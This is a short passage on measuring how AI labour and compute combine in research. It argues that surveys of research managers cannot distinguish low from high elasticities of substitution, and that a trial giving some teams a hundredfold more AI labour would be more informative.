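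Random trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be hard to interpret. If labour and compute start in balance, doubling labour alone raises the pace by 33 per cent when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5 and by 46 per cent when it is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. A hundredfold increase in labour would multiply the pace by 1.98 at the lower value and 30.25 at the higher, but no manager has experience of such an increase. A trial that gave some teams a hundred times as much AI labour as others, with the same compute for experiments, would be much more informative.
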